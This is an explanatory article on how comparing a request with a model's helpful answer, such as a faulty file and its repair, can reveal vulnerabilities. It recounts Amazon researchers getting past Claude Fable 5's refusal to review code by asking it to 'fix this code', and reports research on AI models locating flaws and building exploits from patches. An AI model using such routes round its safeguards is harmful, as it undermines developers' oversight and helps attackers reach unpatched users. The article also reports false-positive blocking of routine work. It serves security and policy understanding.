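# Hazardous information carried in the difference between a request and a helpful answer

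## What does it mean for harm to lie between a request and its answer?

An AI model can pass on dangerous knowledge by answering a request for it. It can also do so when the request and the answer each look harmless, if a person who has both can learn something dangerous by comparing them. For example, when a programmer submits a faulty file and gets back a working one, comparing the two files shows where the fault was. An *exchange* is a request together with its answer, and *the difference* is what a person who holds the request learns by comparing it with the answer. The difference matters for safety because companies guard their models partly with automatic filters, some of which read only one side of the exchange.

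### How companies guard a model

The models here are large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, which produce text (including computer code) in reply to text. Before release, the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. This training sometimes fails, and some people look for *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, so developers add further layers. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), a review for policymakers, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this strategy as defence in depth. Developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that if one fails, the damage is limited.

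Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company guards against misuse of its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, suspended it within days after a US government order and, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), restored it about two weeks later. The company trains the model to decline harmful requests and reviews past use for patterns of misuse. It also uses *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that run during the conversation and block the model when somebody asks for something potentially harmful or when the model starts to produce it.

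A blocked request may still get an answer. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the system passes a flagged request to a weaker model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8, and informs the user. Anthropic's early figures showed this *fallback* occurring in fewer than 5% of sessions. The announcement also states that the company keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days for later review, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, layers its defences similarly. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model alone and cautions that they measure only one layer of defence, since the public version has classifiers around it.

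*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first generation of classifiers. The company wrote a "constitution", a list of principles about which content to allow and which to block. It then had Claude generate many artificial requests and answers of both kinds, and trained two classifiers on them. The *input classifier* checked only the request, and the *output-only classifier* checked only the answer.

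*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate input and output classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. It first assesses the request alone, as an input classifier would. Then, while the model is still writing, it takes the new tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches and judges each batch in light of everything that came before, including the request. In their first comparison, the researchers used their existing input classifier and let it continue reading into the answer. They wanted a defence against people who get the model to disguise its answers, which isn't necessary when the answer is a repaired file.

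### A file with one line changed

Suppose a teacher's 1,000-line program for printing school calendars gets leap years wrong. The teacher pastes the whole file into a chat and asks for a fix. The model returns the whole file with line 612 changed and adds no comment.

Comparing the old and new files shows where the bug was, because they differ only at line 612. The new file by itself is a working calendar program, and nothing in it marks line 612 as previously wrong. Someone who has only the old file and can't find the bug by reading it knows at most that there is a bug somewhere.

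Information theory puts a number on this. A bit is what one learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely, and picking one item out of *N* equally likely items takes log₂ *N* bits. Let *L* be the number of the changed line, and let *H* be the uncertainty about *L*, in bits, that remains for somebody who holds whatever stands after the bar. If every line was equally likely to be the changed one, then

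*H*(*L* | new file) − *H*(*L* | new file, old file) = log₂ 1,000 − 0 ≈ 9.97 bits.

So the comparison is worth about 10 bits, or ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

The figure depends on what the programmer already knows and what else the model changed. A programmer who had already narrowed the bug to ten lines gains only log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, and one who had already found it gains nothing. If the model had also tidied four other lines, the comparison would leave five candidates and the gain would drop to log₂ 200, about 7.6 bits. If the model had written "leap-year bug fixed here" next to line 612, the new file alone would show where the bug was, and the comparison would add nothing about its location.

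Bits also measure only how much searching the comparison saves, not how much damage the answer could do. Ten bits about a bank's software might do harm that ten bits about a school calendar would not. The term for this second quantity is *capability gain*, or uplift, which means how far an answer takes a person beyond what they could already do with other tools. Anthropic uses it as one of four measures in a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, where a result that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools scores zero.

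The person who made the request can always compare the old file with the new one, because they already had the old file. A colleague who receives only the new file can't make that comparison, and neither can an output-only classifier. A short proof settles part of the question of what any such classifier can distinguish.

### Four kinds of case

The calendar program is a case of *repair*, which exposes a flaw. Exposing the leap-year error is harmless. But if line 612 had contained a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that an attacker could use, the same comparison would have shown exactly where it was, and everyone still running the old version would still have it. A change that removes such a flaw is a *patch*. Anthropic acknowledges in its account of Fable 5's security classifiers that seeing a patch sometimes allows an attacker to build an *exploit*, meaning code or a procedure that uses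 the vulnerability.

In *correction*, the asker has something that does not work yet. Suppose a bread recipe fails because it calls for water at 60 °C, which kills the yeast. The asker sends the recipe, and the whole answer is "use water at 35 °C". The answer contains only a temperature, but it is enough to make the recipe work. A correction to a dangerous procedure could be just as short and bland, and it would turn a procedure that fails into one that works.

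The harder a mistake is to find without help, the more useful its correction is. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to break its classifiers and gave participants an automatic grader for the answers they extracted. Anthropic later pointed out that a real wrongdoer has no grader and can test an answer only by following it, which is slower and much more difficult. A model that finds the mistake spares the wrongdoer some of that trial and error.

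In *restoration*, the answer supplies text that was hidden in the request. Suppose a school leaves who plays the ghost out of its play programme, to keep the surprise. A pupil pastes in the programme with some rehearsal notes and asks the model to work out the name. The model answers "Margaret". Neither the programme nor the name reveals the casting by itself, but together they give 5 bits of information to a pupil who thought all 32 cast members equally likely, and they spoil the surprise. If the page were a court document with a witness's name blacked out, the same two steps would undo the witness's protection. The model may guess wrong, in which case the asker learns nothing true and may not know it.

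The smallest answers come from *flagging*. For example, the asker sends a page of sums and the model replies only that the total is wrong. If right and wrong were equally likely beforehand, this reply carries one bit of information. It can be more useful than its size suggests, because someone who trusted the total would never have looked for the mistake. A reply that also names the faulty row tells the asker where to look.

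Real answers mix these. A model that repairs a file will often add a sentence about what was wrong with it, and a reader can then learn from the answer alone much of what comparing it with the request would have shown. In that case, little or none of the harm lies in the difference.

A related problem is easy to confuse with this one because in both, the parts look innocent and the whole does not. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intent, though the conversation as a whole can. In those tests, the whole conversation reveals something about the user, whereas the difference between a request and a helpful answer reveals hazardous information to the user, who may have had no bad intent.

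### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He excluded harm from false information. A dangerous procedure that fails because of an error is therefore, as far as the error goes, not yet a hazard of this kind, but it becomes one when someone corrects the error.

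Bostrom sorts these hazards by how the information is transferred and by what harm it does. Of the six modes of transfer, two fit the four kinds of case well. One is the *data hazard*, where the risk comes from specific facts, such as those in a blueprint. The right temperature in a correction and the missing name in a restoration are such facts, and the asker did not have them.

The other is the *attention hazard*, where merely pointing at something potent raises the risk, even if it is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has to search countless ways to do harm for the ones that work, so anything that narrows the search helps. Repair fits this description closely. The person who sent in the old file already had every line of it, including the bad one, and the comparison adds a pointer to that line. The 10 bits measure how much the pointer narrows the search. Flagging fits as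 well, though its pointer is vaguer.

The *idea hazard*, where a general idea is dangerous even without details, fits less well. An answer containing such an idea would usually convey it to any reader, even one who hadn't seen the request.

Repair and correction mostly pose what Bostrom calls *enemy hazards*, in which an adversary obtains information and becomes a greater threat. Restoration can pose an *embarrassment hazard*, in which disclosing facts about a person causes distress or damages a reputation, though a witness whose name gets out may face worse than embarrassment. Bostrom counts the anonymity of patients, clients, reviewers and voters among the cases in which people deliberately maintain ignorance and most others accept it. He also remarks that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable, which is relevant to declining to flag.

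Bostrom's typology fits this case imperfectly. None of its categories depends on how many texts a reader needs to get the information, and the standard examples (the genetic sequence of a pathogen, the design of a bomb) are each complete in one document. The typology helps in judging what harm a given difference could do, but not in finding one.

### Why these are ordinary tasks

Nobody would design an assistant that refused all four. Fixing code is one of the main uses of these models. Teachers correct procedures, editors flag errors, and historians fill the gaps in damaged letters.

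Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's security classifiers should allow includes debugging, secure coding, patch management, and fixing vulnerabilities that are simple or already identified. It classes all of these as benign uses with little or no chance of abuse. The same document contains the warning about attackers who learn from patches. Both can be right, because a patch protects everyone who installs it, but people can sometimes learn about the flaw by studying it. Anthropic cites security specialists' long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find flaws and disclose them responsibly.

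Work that serves both protective and harmful purposes is called *dual use*, and it is not limited to software. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research in which scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with such work can read the same whoever sends it. For the riskier kinds of security work, such as break-in tests that a company commissions on its own systems, Anthropic holds that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authority, details that the request may not include.

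Caution therefore also hinders people with ordinary purposes. Anthropic deliberately accepts many *false positives*, or harmless exchanges that a classifier blocks. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. When the company strengthened Fable 5's security classifier in June 2026, it warned that routine coding and debugging would trigger it more often. It launched the model with almost every biology query blocked. An update in August cut the number of biology queries sent to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, which mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development.

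## How did "fix this code" lead to a model's suspension?

In June 2026 the US government used export law to restrict Claude Fable 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. The one outside expert who has publicly described their paper says the key prompt was "fix this code", which is among the most ordinary requests people make of these models.

### From release to return

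Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities, so only its safeguards limited what the public could do with them. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

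On 12 June the government put both models under export controls, which limit the technology that may go to foreigners. US rules count giving a controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export even when that person is in the United States, as Kahn explains in *‘Fix this code’* (2026). The order therefore covered Anthropic's noncitizen employees as well as customers abroad. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

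Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and with Amazon. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier.

### Two accounts of the Amazon paper

The Amazon paper is unpublished, so outsiders depend on what two of its readers have written about it. One is Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created the first bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic showed her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. She describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

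Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities from the CVE list, a public register of software flaws, and new code with deliberately planted ones. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus (another of Anthropic's models) to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and manually turned the output, in several steps, into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris considers this the daily work of defenders, who find a flaw, fix it and test the fix.

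Anthropic describes the paper differently. It says the researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The accounts differ on what the final code was and who wrote it. Moussouris describes people turning the model's output into tests, while Anthropic describes the model itself writing a demonstration. The tests and the demonstration may be the same code, but outsiders can't tell without the paper. The difference matters because a model that writes the demonstration does skilled work that an attacker with only a patch would still have to do.

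The test's design also limits what it could establish. The catalogued flaws were public and the others had been planted, so comparing the repaired files with the originals would have told the researchers little about the software. They learned instead that the model would repair flaws in code it had refused to review. The planted flaws are better evidence of skill, since the model's training data could have included the catalogued flaws and their published fixes. Neither group shows how Fable 5 would have done on real, undiscovered flaws, which an attacker would want most.

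Even so, the result exposes a weakness in refusing requests by topic. Kahn points out that the model had to find the vulnerabilities to fix them, so an attacker could potentially use the same process to find them. Refusing to review the file protected little if repairing it revealed where the vulnerabilities were.

### The dispute over the controls

Only second-hand reports give the government's reasons. The security professionals who petitioned against the controls wrote that the justification was a unique "uplift" in capabilities that Fable provided over other AI models. Kahn reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone to the White House about the finding. He also cites a story from the news site Axios in which an unnamed source suggested that politics played a part, because the administration objected to Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer.

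The public facts still support a case for acting quickly. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the "test ranges" that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking ability, and Fable 5 was a Mythos-class model available to anyone. If a plain request to fix code could get past Fable 5's safeguards, officials had reason to ask what other requests could. They also could not immediately tell whether the method unlocked only routine work or also the abilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

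Moussouris called the directive hasty and misguided. She mainly argued that the behaviour in the paper "cannot meaningfully be fixed". The prompts worked because they were defensive requests, she said, so removing the capability would make the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. She also expected many other models to match Fable and Mythos within months, including foreign models and models with downloadable weights, which US export controls cannot restrict.

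Moussouris also argued from the history of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries on exports of arms and dual-use technology. In 2013 it added controls on "intrusion software" so broad that they covered vulnerability disclosure and the response to attacks. She served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating those terms and eventually won exemptions for defensive work. She expected the Fable controls to do the same kind of damage, slowing defenders without impeding attackers.

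Software developers had a simpler objection. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a short commentary with the same title as Moussouris's essay, Willison (2026) remarks that coding models exist to fix bugs and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls. About 100 security professionals signed it, from universities and companies such as Nvidia, Google and Adobe. As Kahn quotes it, the letter concedes that Mythos-class models "are quite good at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits" but denies that they are uniquely good. It lists other models that can review code in much the same way, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi. The signatories were experts in this work, but Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the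 Amazon paper, so the letter is evidence of what such models can generally do and adds little about what Fable 5 did in this test.

Anthropic then ran the comparison and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the report. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and had given access only to routine defensive work. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the test is simple and Anthropic named the models, so anyone with the Amazon material could repeat it.

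The comparison answers the uplift argument only for the flaws in the paper. Later evidence suggests that the model might find others that other models can't. In November, Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported a figure that Anthropic got from an unnamed security firm: one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found had escaped every other frontier model the firm tested. Mythos 5.2 is stronger than the model the government restricted in June, so the figure can't show that the controls were justified. It does suggest that the government's general worry had substance, even if the Amazon paper was a poor example of it.

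### The new classifier

Anthropic responded by working with the government to train a classifier that targets the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that the few answers that still get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The company also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

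The price was the extra blocking of routine coding and debugging, for which Anthropic gave no figure.

Moussouris had said that no meaningful fix was possible and predicted that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure seems to contradict her first claim, but Anthropic's own warning about routine coding supports the second, at least in part. A classifier that blocked every repair request would also stop the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, so judging whether the new one does better requires knowing how many ordinary repairs it lets through. Anthropic did not give that figure or specify whether the classifier reads the request, the answer or both.

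The remedy looks stranger still because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities. For the flaws in the Amazon paper, the block may therefore change little except which model finds them. It adds protection only when the file contains a flaw that Fable 5 could find and Opus 4.8 could not. That fits Anthropic's stated goal of preventing uniquely dangerous behaviour rather than suppressing every low-risk defensive task.

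### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a *safety margin*. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the tradeoff of a wider margin. Suppose 100 of 100,000 coding requests are harmful, and the classifier scores every request for how risky it looks. With a high threshold, it might block 90 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, while lowering the threshold to widen the margin might raise those numbers to 99 and 5,000. The lower threshold stops nine more harmful requests but blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or 500 for each additional harmful request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed request could do.

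Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described the filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. According to the open letter, the filters amused security professionals on launch day.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 had the second-best score, 93.18%, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the testers counted blocked questions as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped to 94th place. This overstates the loss in ordinary use, because the questions have nothing to do with repairing code and a user whose request goes to the weaker model still gets an answer. But it shows how much harmless material a wide margin can block.

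The margin also buffers against jailbreaks, which Anthropic distinguishes by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something inside the margin, which the classifier would normally block but which is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed the Amazon technique, and every other Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June, as minor.

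Repair requests are hard for this scheme to handle because the margin depends on how risky a request looks, and "fix this code", sent with an ordinary file, looks about as safe as a request can. To block it, a classifier that judges the request alone would have to widen the margin to include ordinary programming, which would block more of programmers' routine work. Anthropic warned of this side effect, but its warning does not establish that the new classifier works this way.

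### Four categories of cyber use

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its security classifiers are meant to block. The list sorts requests by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's aim for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; writing or debugging malware; sabotaging power or water systems | Block all of it |
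| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests; writing exploits; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block it until the company can better restrict access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools already find; scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; secure coding; fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities | Allow it, and treat any blocks as likely false positives |

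The list treats fixing a simple or known flaw as benign, but it treats "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, Anthropic's term for finding flaws that other models miss, as high risk. A model often has to find a flaw before it can fix it, for example when a user sends a file and asks for a fix without naming a flaw.

So the category of a "fix this code" request depends on what is wrong with the code. If the file has a simple bug, the request is benign. If it has a vulnerability that other tools would also have found, the request is low-risk dual use. If it has a vulnerability that only Fable 5 could find, fixing it involves high-uplift vulnerability finding, and the repaired file shows the user where the vulnerability is. The user may not know in advance which case applies, and a classifier that sees only the request would have to find the flaw itself. Anthropic's list has no entry for repairing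 a difficult flaw that nobody has identified, which is the case where the two entries conflict.

By the list, the Amazon work was mostly benign or low-risk. Its catalogued flaws had already been identified, and weaker models could find all the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 did. Anthropic's description of the work as a borderline case for the safeguards is consistent with that assessment. So is its decision to block the technique anyway, since the margin is meant to block low-risk requests.

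The boundary between low and high risk also shifts over time because it depends on what other widely available models can find. A vulnerability that was high-risk in June could be low-risk by December, once a rival's model can also find it. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks uses the same moving baseline. A classifier trained on older examples would keep blocking requests that had become low-risk by the company's own definition.

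Some categories depend on the kind of program in the request. Debugging, for example, is benign for ordinary software and prohibited for malware, though the steps may be identical. A classifier can often apply that rule from the submitted program, but how hard a hidden flaw is to find is harder to estimate.

### From Fable 5.1 to the release pause

Over the following months, Anthropic loosened its rules on finding vulnerabilities but kept those on exploits. In August 2026 it widened defenders' access to Mythos 5 by restricting the model's outputs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the risk is greatest when users interact with the model directly, because malicious users can try to steer it, and much lower when users can receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert. This arrangement limits what an attacker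 can ask for, but anyone who has the old code can still compare it with the patch to look for the vulnerability it fixes.

Fable 5.1 followed at the start of September. It is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the changes partly as a response to customers' complaints about those safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* (2026) quotes the new rule, which lets people use the model to discover software vulnerabilities, "though not to develop exploits for them". Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in security work. Two outside organisations tested the safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated tests. Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe class.

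A company can cut false positives by making its classifier better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or by permitting things it used to block. Anthropic attributes the 60% reduction partly to the second, but doesn't say how much of it. The reduction therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier had become at judging a doubtful repair.

The change of rule matters more to the "fix this code" problem than the percentage does. Three months after the government restricted a model that had found vulnerabilities under the guise of fixing them, its successor, Fable 5.1, could find them on request. If users may ask directly where a file's vulnerabilities are, they learn nothing more about them from a repaired version of the file. The safeguard then has to prevent users from getting a working exploit for a flaw they already know about.

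Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Pogorelec reports that in early testing its classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than those of Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in security and 40% in biology. These figures cover all blocks, while the earlier 60% covered only false positives, so they can't be combined. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. The model still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and passes blocked security requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that organisations that need more access can apply for Mythos 5.2.

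Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of other new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

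The same essay announced a separate decision to delay training the company's next model by at least six weeks. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to any specific incident, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The release pause is consistent with Anthropic's confidence in Fable 5.2, because stronger models must meet a higher standard. A stronger model will probably find more flaws that no other model can, so each repair that a classifier wrongly allows could reveal more. But the passage Johnson quotes doesn't specify a kind of misuse, and the shortfall may have had nothing to do with repaired code.

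## What does a software patch reveal about the flaw it closes?

Anyone who has the old version of a program can compare it with a published patch to look for the flaw, just as a user can compare a faulty file with a model's repair of it. Attackers made this comparison by hand long before language models could help. In recent tests, models quickly and cheaply located most of the flaws that the patches fixed, but turned far fewer of them into exploits.

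### Why a fix points to the flaw

Suppose the school calendar program asks for the number of a month. The old version accepts any number, and the new version rejects everything above 12. Someone who compares the two learns that the old version lacked a check, where the check belongs, and which inputs the old version mishandles. If *A*(old) and *A*(new) are the sets of inputs that each version accepts, the troublesome inputs are those that only the old one accepts:

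*A*(old) − *A*(new) = {13, 14, 15, …}.

Many security flaws have this structure. The program accepts something it should refuse, and the fix adds the missing check.

Comparing the patched and unpatched versions endangers only people who still run the old one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 computers install the patch each day, so that all have it after ten days. If attackers have a working exploit on day *T*, the remaining exposure is 50(10 − *T*)² computer-days. This is 1,250 for an exploit on day 5 and 5,000 for one on the day of release, so having the exploit five days earlier quadruples the exposure.

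Some computers go unpatched for much longer. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. Almost two months after its disclosure, 3% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular were still vulnerable.

### The 2008 experiment

Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, showed that software could generate an exploit from a patch without a human analyst. Their system compared the old and patched versions of five Microsoft programs, looked for added checks, and calculated an input that would fail one. It produced an exploit for all five, usually within minutes and in the fastest case in under 30 seconds. For three of the five, the researchers knew of no public exploit.

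At the time, it took about 24 hours for 80% of the computers using Windows Update to check for a new patch. Brumley and colleagues warned that anyone who received a patch early could attack those still waiting for it.

In *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), Errata Security argued that Brumley and colleagues' paper was overstated, because a working exploit takes many steps and the paper automated only one of them, in certain cases. The criticism has some merit. Brumley and colleagues counted any input that makes a program break a safety rule as an exploit, and three of their five exploits at first only crashed the program. Their method also needed a patch that added a check, since the check showed which inputs were dangerous. A programmer could instead fix a flaw by giving the program more room for a long input, which adds no such check.

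The dispute was about how much a patch helps an attacker. The attacker has to notice that a change is a security fix, work out which flaw it closed, and build an exploit for that flaw. Language models are better at some of these tasks than others.

### Recognising a security fix

Open-source projects publish their changes as they make them, and some, notably the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), fix security flaws without drawing attention to them. The public warning, called an advisory, often comes late, if it comes at all. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues, 2026) cites a median delay of 25 days between a patch and its advisory. Someone who can recognise a security fix unaided can therefore often learn of the flaw weeks before the public is warned.

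In May 2026, Jeff Kaufman tested whether three AI models could recognise one quiet Linux fix as a security fix. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all did so when given the complete entry in the project's history. Given only the changed lines, Gemini rated the change as certainly a security fix, ChatGPT as probably one and Claude as probably not one. Kaufman ran each test once and, as the post stresses, had no control group, so a model that called every change a security fix would have passed.

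Loose and colleagues, at the University of Lübeck, ran a much larger test with the controls that Kaufman's lacked. They trained 270 models on collections totaling more than 180,000 changes, including both security fixes and other changes. When they limited false alarms to 0.5% of the other changes, every one of these models that saw only the code missed at least 80% of the security fixes. In a project with 100 security fixes among 10,000 changes, such a model would catch at most 20 of the fixes and raise up to 50 false alarms. Models that read only the programmer's description of each change did nearly as well as models that read everything.

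These models were much weaker than the ones Kaufman used. The Lübeck researchers also tried leading models, but Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly gave the flaw's catalogue number, which suggests that it had memorized the published case. Kaufman's models couldn't have answered from memory, because the fix was only days old.

A hobby project gives some idea of what a monitor can do when it reads the descriptions too. In *Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert*, the security researcher who writes as Spaceraccoon describes using a language model to monitor ten open-source projects for three months, recently for about $5 a week. Of the 152 changes the monitor flagged, 47 matched published vulnerabilities, an AI agent confirmed another 64, and 41 were false alarms. The monitor flagged 35 of the 47 before their official publication, by two days on average. The false alarms came mostly from changes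 without a helpful description. Spaceraccoon doesn't say how many fixes the monitor missed, so the share it catches is unknown.

A user who asks a model to fix a file skips this task because they already know the answer is a fix. Anyone who downloads a release that its maker labels as a security update also skips it.

### Locating the flaw

Two companies that sell security services tested language models on this task in 2025, using patches for programs whose source code was not available. Both were reporting on their own systems. They also gave the models the software maker's public description of the flaw, which narrows the search.

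*Patch Wednesday* (Dahan, 2025) describes a test at Akamai of a system run on three months of Windows updates. The system identified the right file 88.6% of the time, the right function (a self-contained unit of code) 83.9%, and the right cause 71.4%. It wrote 131 reports at an average cost of about $0.14. Dahan's team checked selected reports by hand, so the percentages depend on which ones they chose. On an update that had changed 3,791 functions in one file, the system identified the wrong functions, but it reported only 20% confidence.

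Bishop Fox's *Vulnerability Discovery with LLM-Powered Patch Diffing* covers four severe flaws. Three Claude models ranked all the changed functions by how likely each was to contain the flaw. The table gives the number of runs in which a flawed function ranked in the top five, and the average time and cost per run.

| Flaw | Changed functions | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
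|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of information | 27 | 10 of 10 (23 min, $0.72) | 10 of 10 (8 min, $2.71) | 10 of 10 (39 min, $2.70) |
| Mishandled text formatting | 134 | 0 of 10 (5 min, $0.43) | 10 of 10 (6 min, $1.71) | 10 of 10 (7 min, $1.66) |
| Bypass of access checks | 1,424 | 7 of 9 (39 min, $9.26) | 10 of 10 (42 min, $35.52) | 0 of 10 (412 min, $34.71) |
| Memory overflow | 708 | 0 of 9 (22 min, $5.77) | 0 of 10 (28 min, $22.30) | 0 of 10 (88 min, $21.79) |

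The easiest case is weak evidence, because two of its 27 functions were flawed and a random ranking would put at least one of them in the top five about a third of the time. The access bypass is stronger evidence. Sonnet 3.7 cut 1,424 candidates to five in every run, a reduction of about 8 bits on the scale that gave 10 for the calendar program, though the newer Sonnet 4 failed every time.

The models did poorly on the memory overflow for reasons that would also trouble a person. The maker's description was unusually short, and most of the 708 changes only added a standard protection. Even after Bishop Fox told the models to ignore those additions, only Haiku ranked the flawed function in its top 25.

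University researchers have since run independent tests with newer models and a stricter standard. The model had to produce an input that crashes the unpatched version, which shows that it has found the flaw and can trigger it. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI model the patches for 100 Linux kernel flaws, drawn from a Google programme that pays people to exploit them. The model reproduced 56 flaws on its first run, at an average of 19 minutes and $4 per attempt. The researchers checked by hand that each crash came from the intended flaw.

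In November, Wijayadi and colleagues made the task harder. They took 100 flaws from 53 open-source projects and gave the models only the compiled programs, without source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found 88 of the flaws, Claude Opus 5 found 85, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 found 64.

GPT-5.6 also attempted 20 of the tasks without the patched version and found 55% of the flaws, compared with 90% when it had both versions. This is the most direct measurement of how much the difference between versions helps, though 20 tasks is a small sample. The benefit is limited because the model found more than half of the flaws without the patch. As models get better at finding flaws unaided, attackers may gain less from seeing a patch.

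### Producing an exploit

In the same test, GPT-5.6 turned 20 of the 100 flaws into working exploits, Opus 5 managed six and Kimi K3 none. The researchers had special access with the companies' safeguards switched off, so the low scores reflect the models' limited ability rather than refusals. An attempt by GPT-5.6 took about two hours and cost $28 on average.

The patch helped here too. On the 20 tasks that GPT-5.6 tried both ways, it built two exploits without the patched version and five with it. The researchers traced 17 of the three models' 26 successes directly to something in the patch. In four others, the model judged the patched flaw too weak to be useful and looked for a different one in the old version. When the researchers took the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited and rebuilt them with standard protections, it succeeded on only two. Chance and technical failures may explain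 part of that drop.

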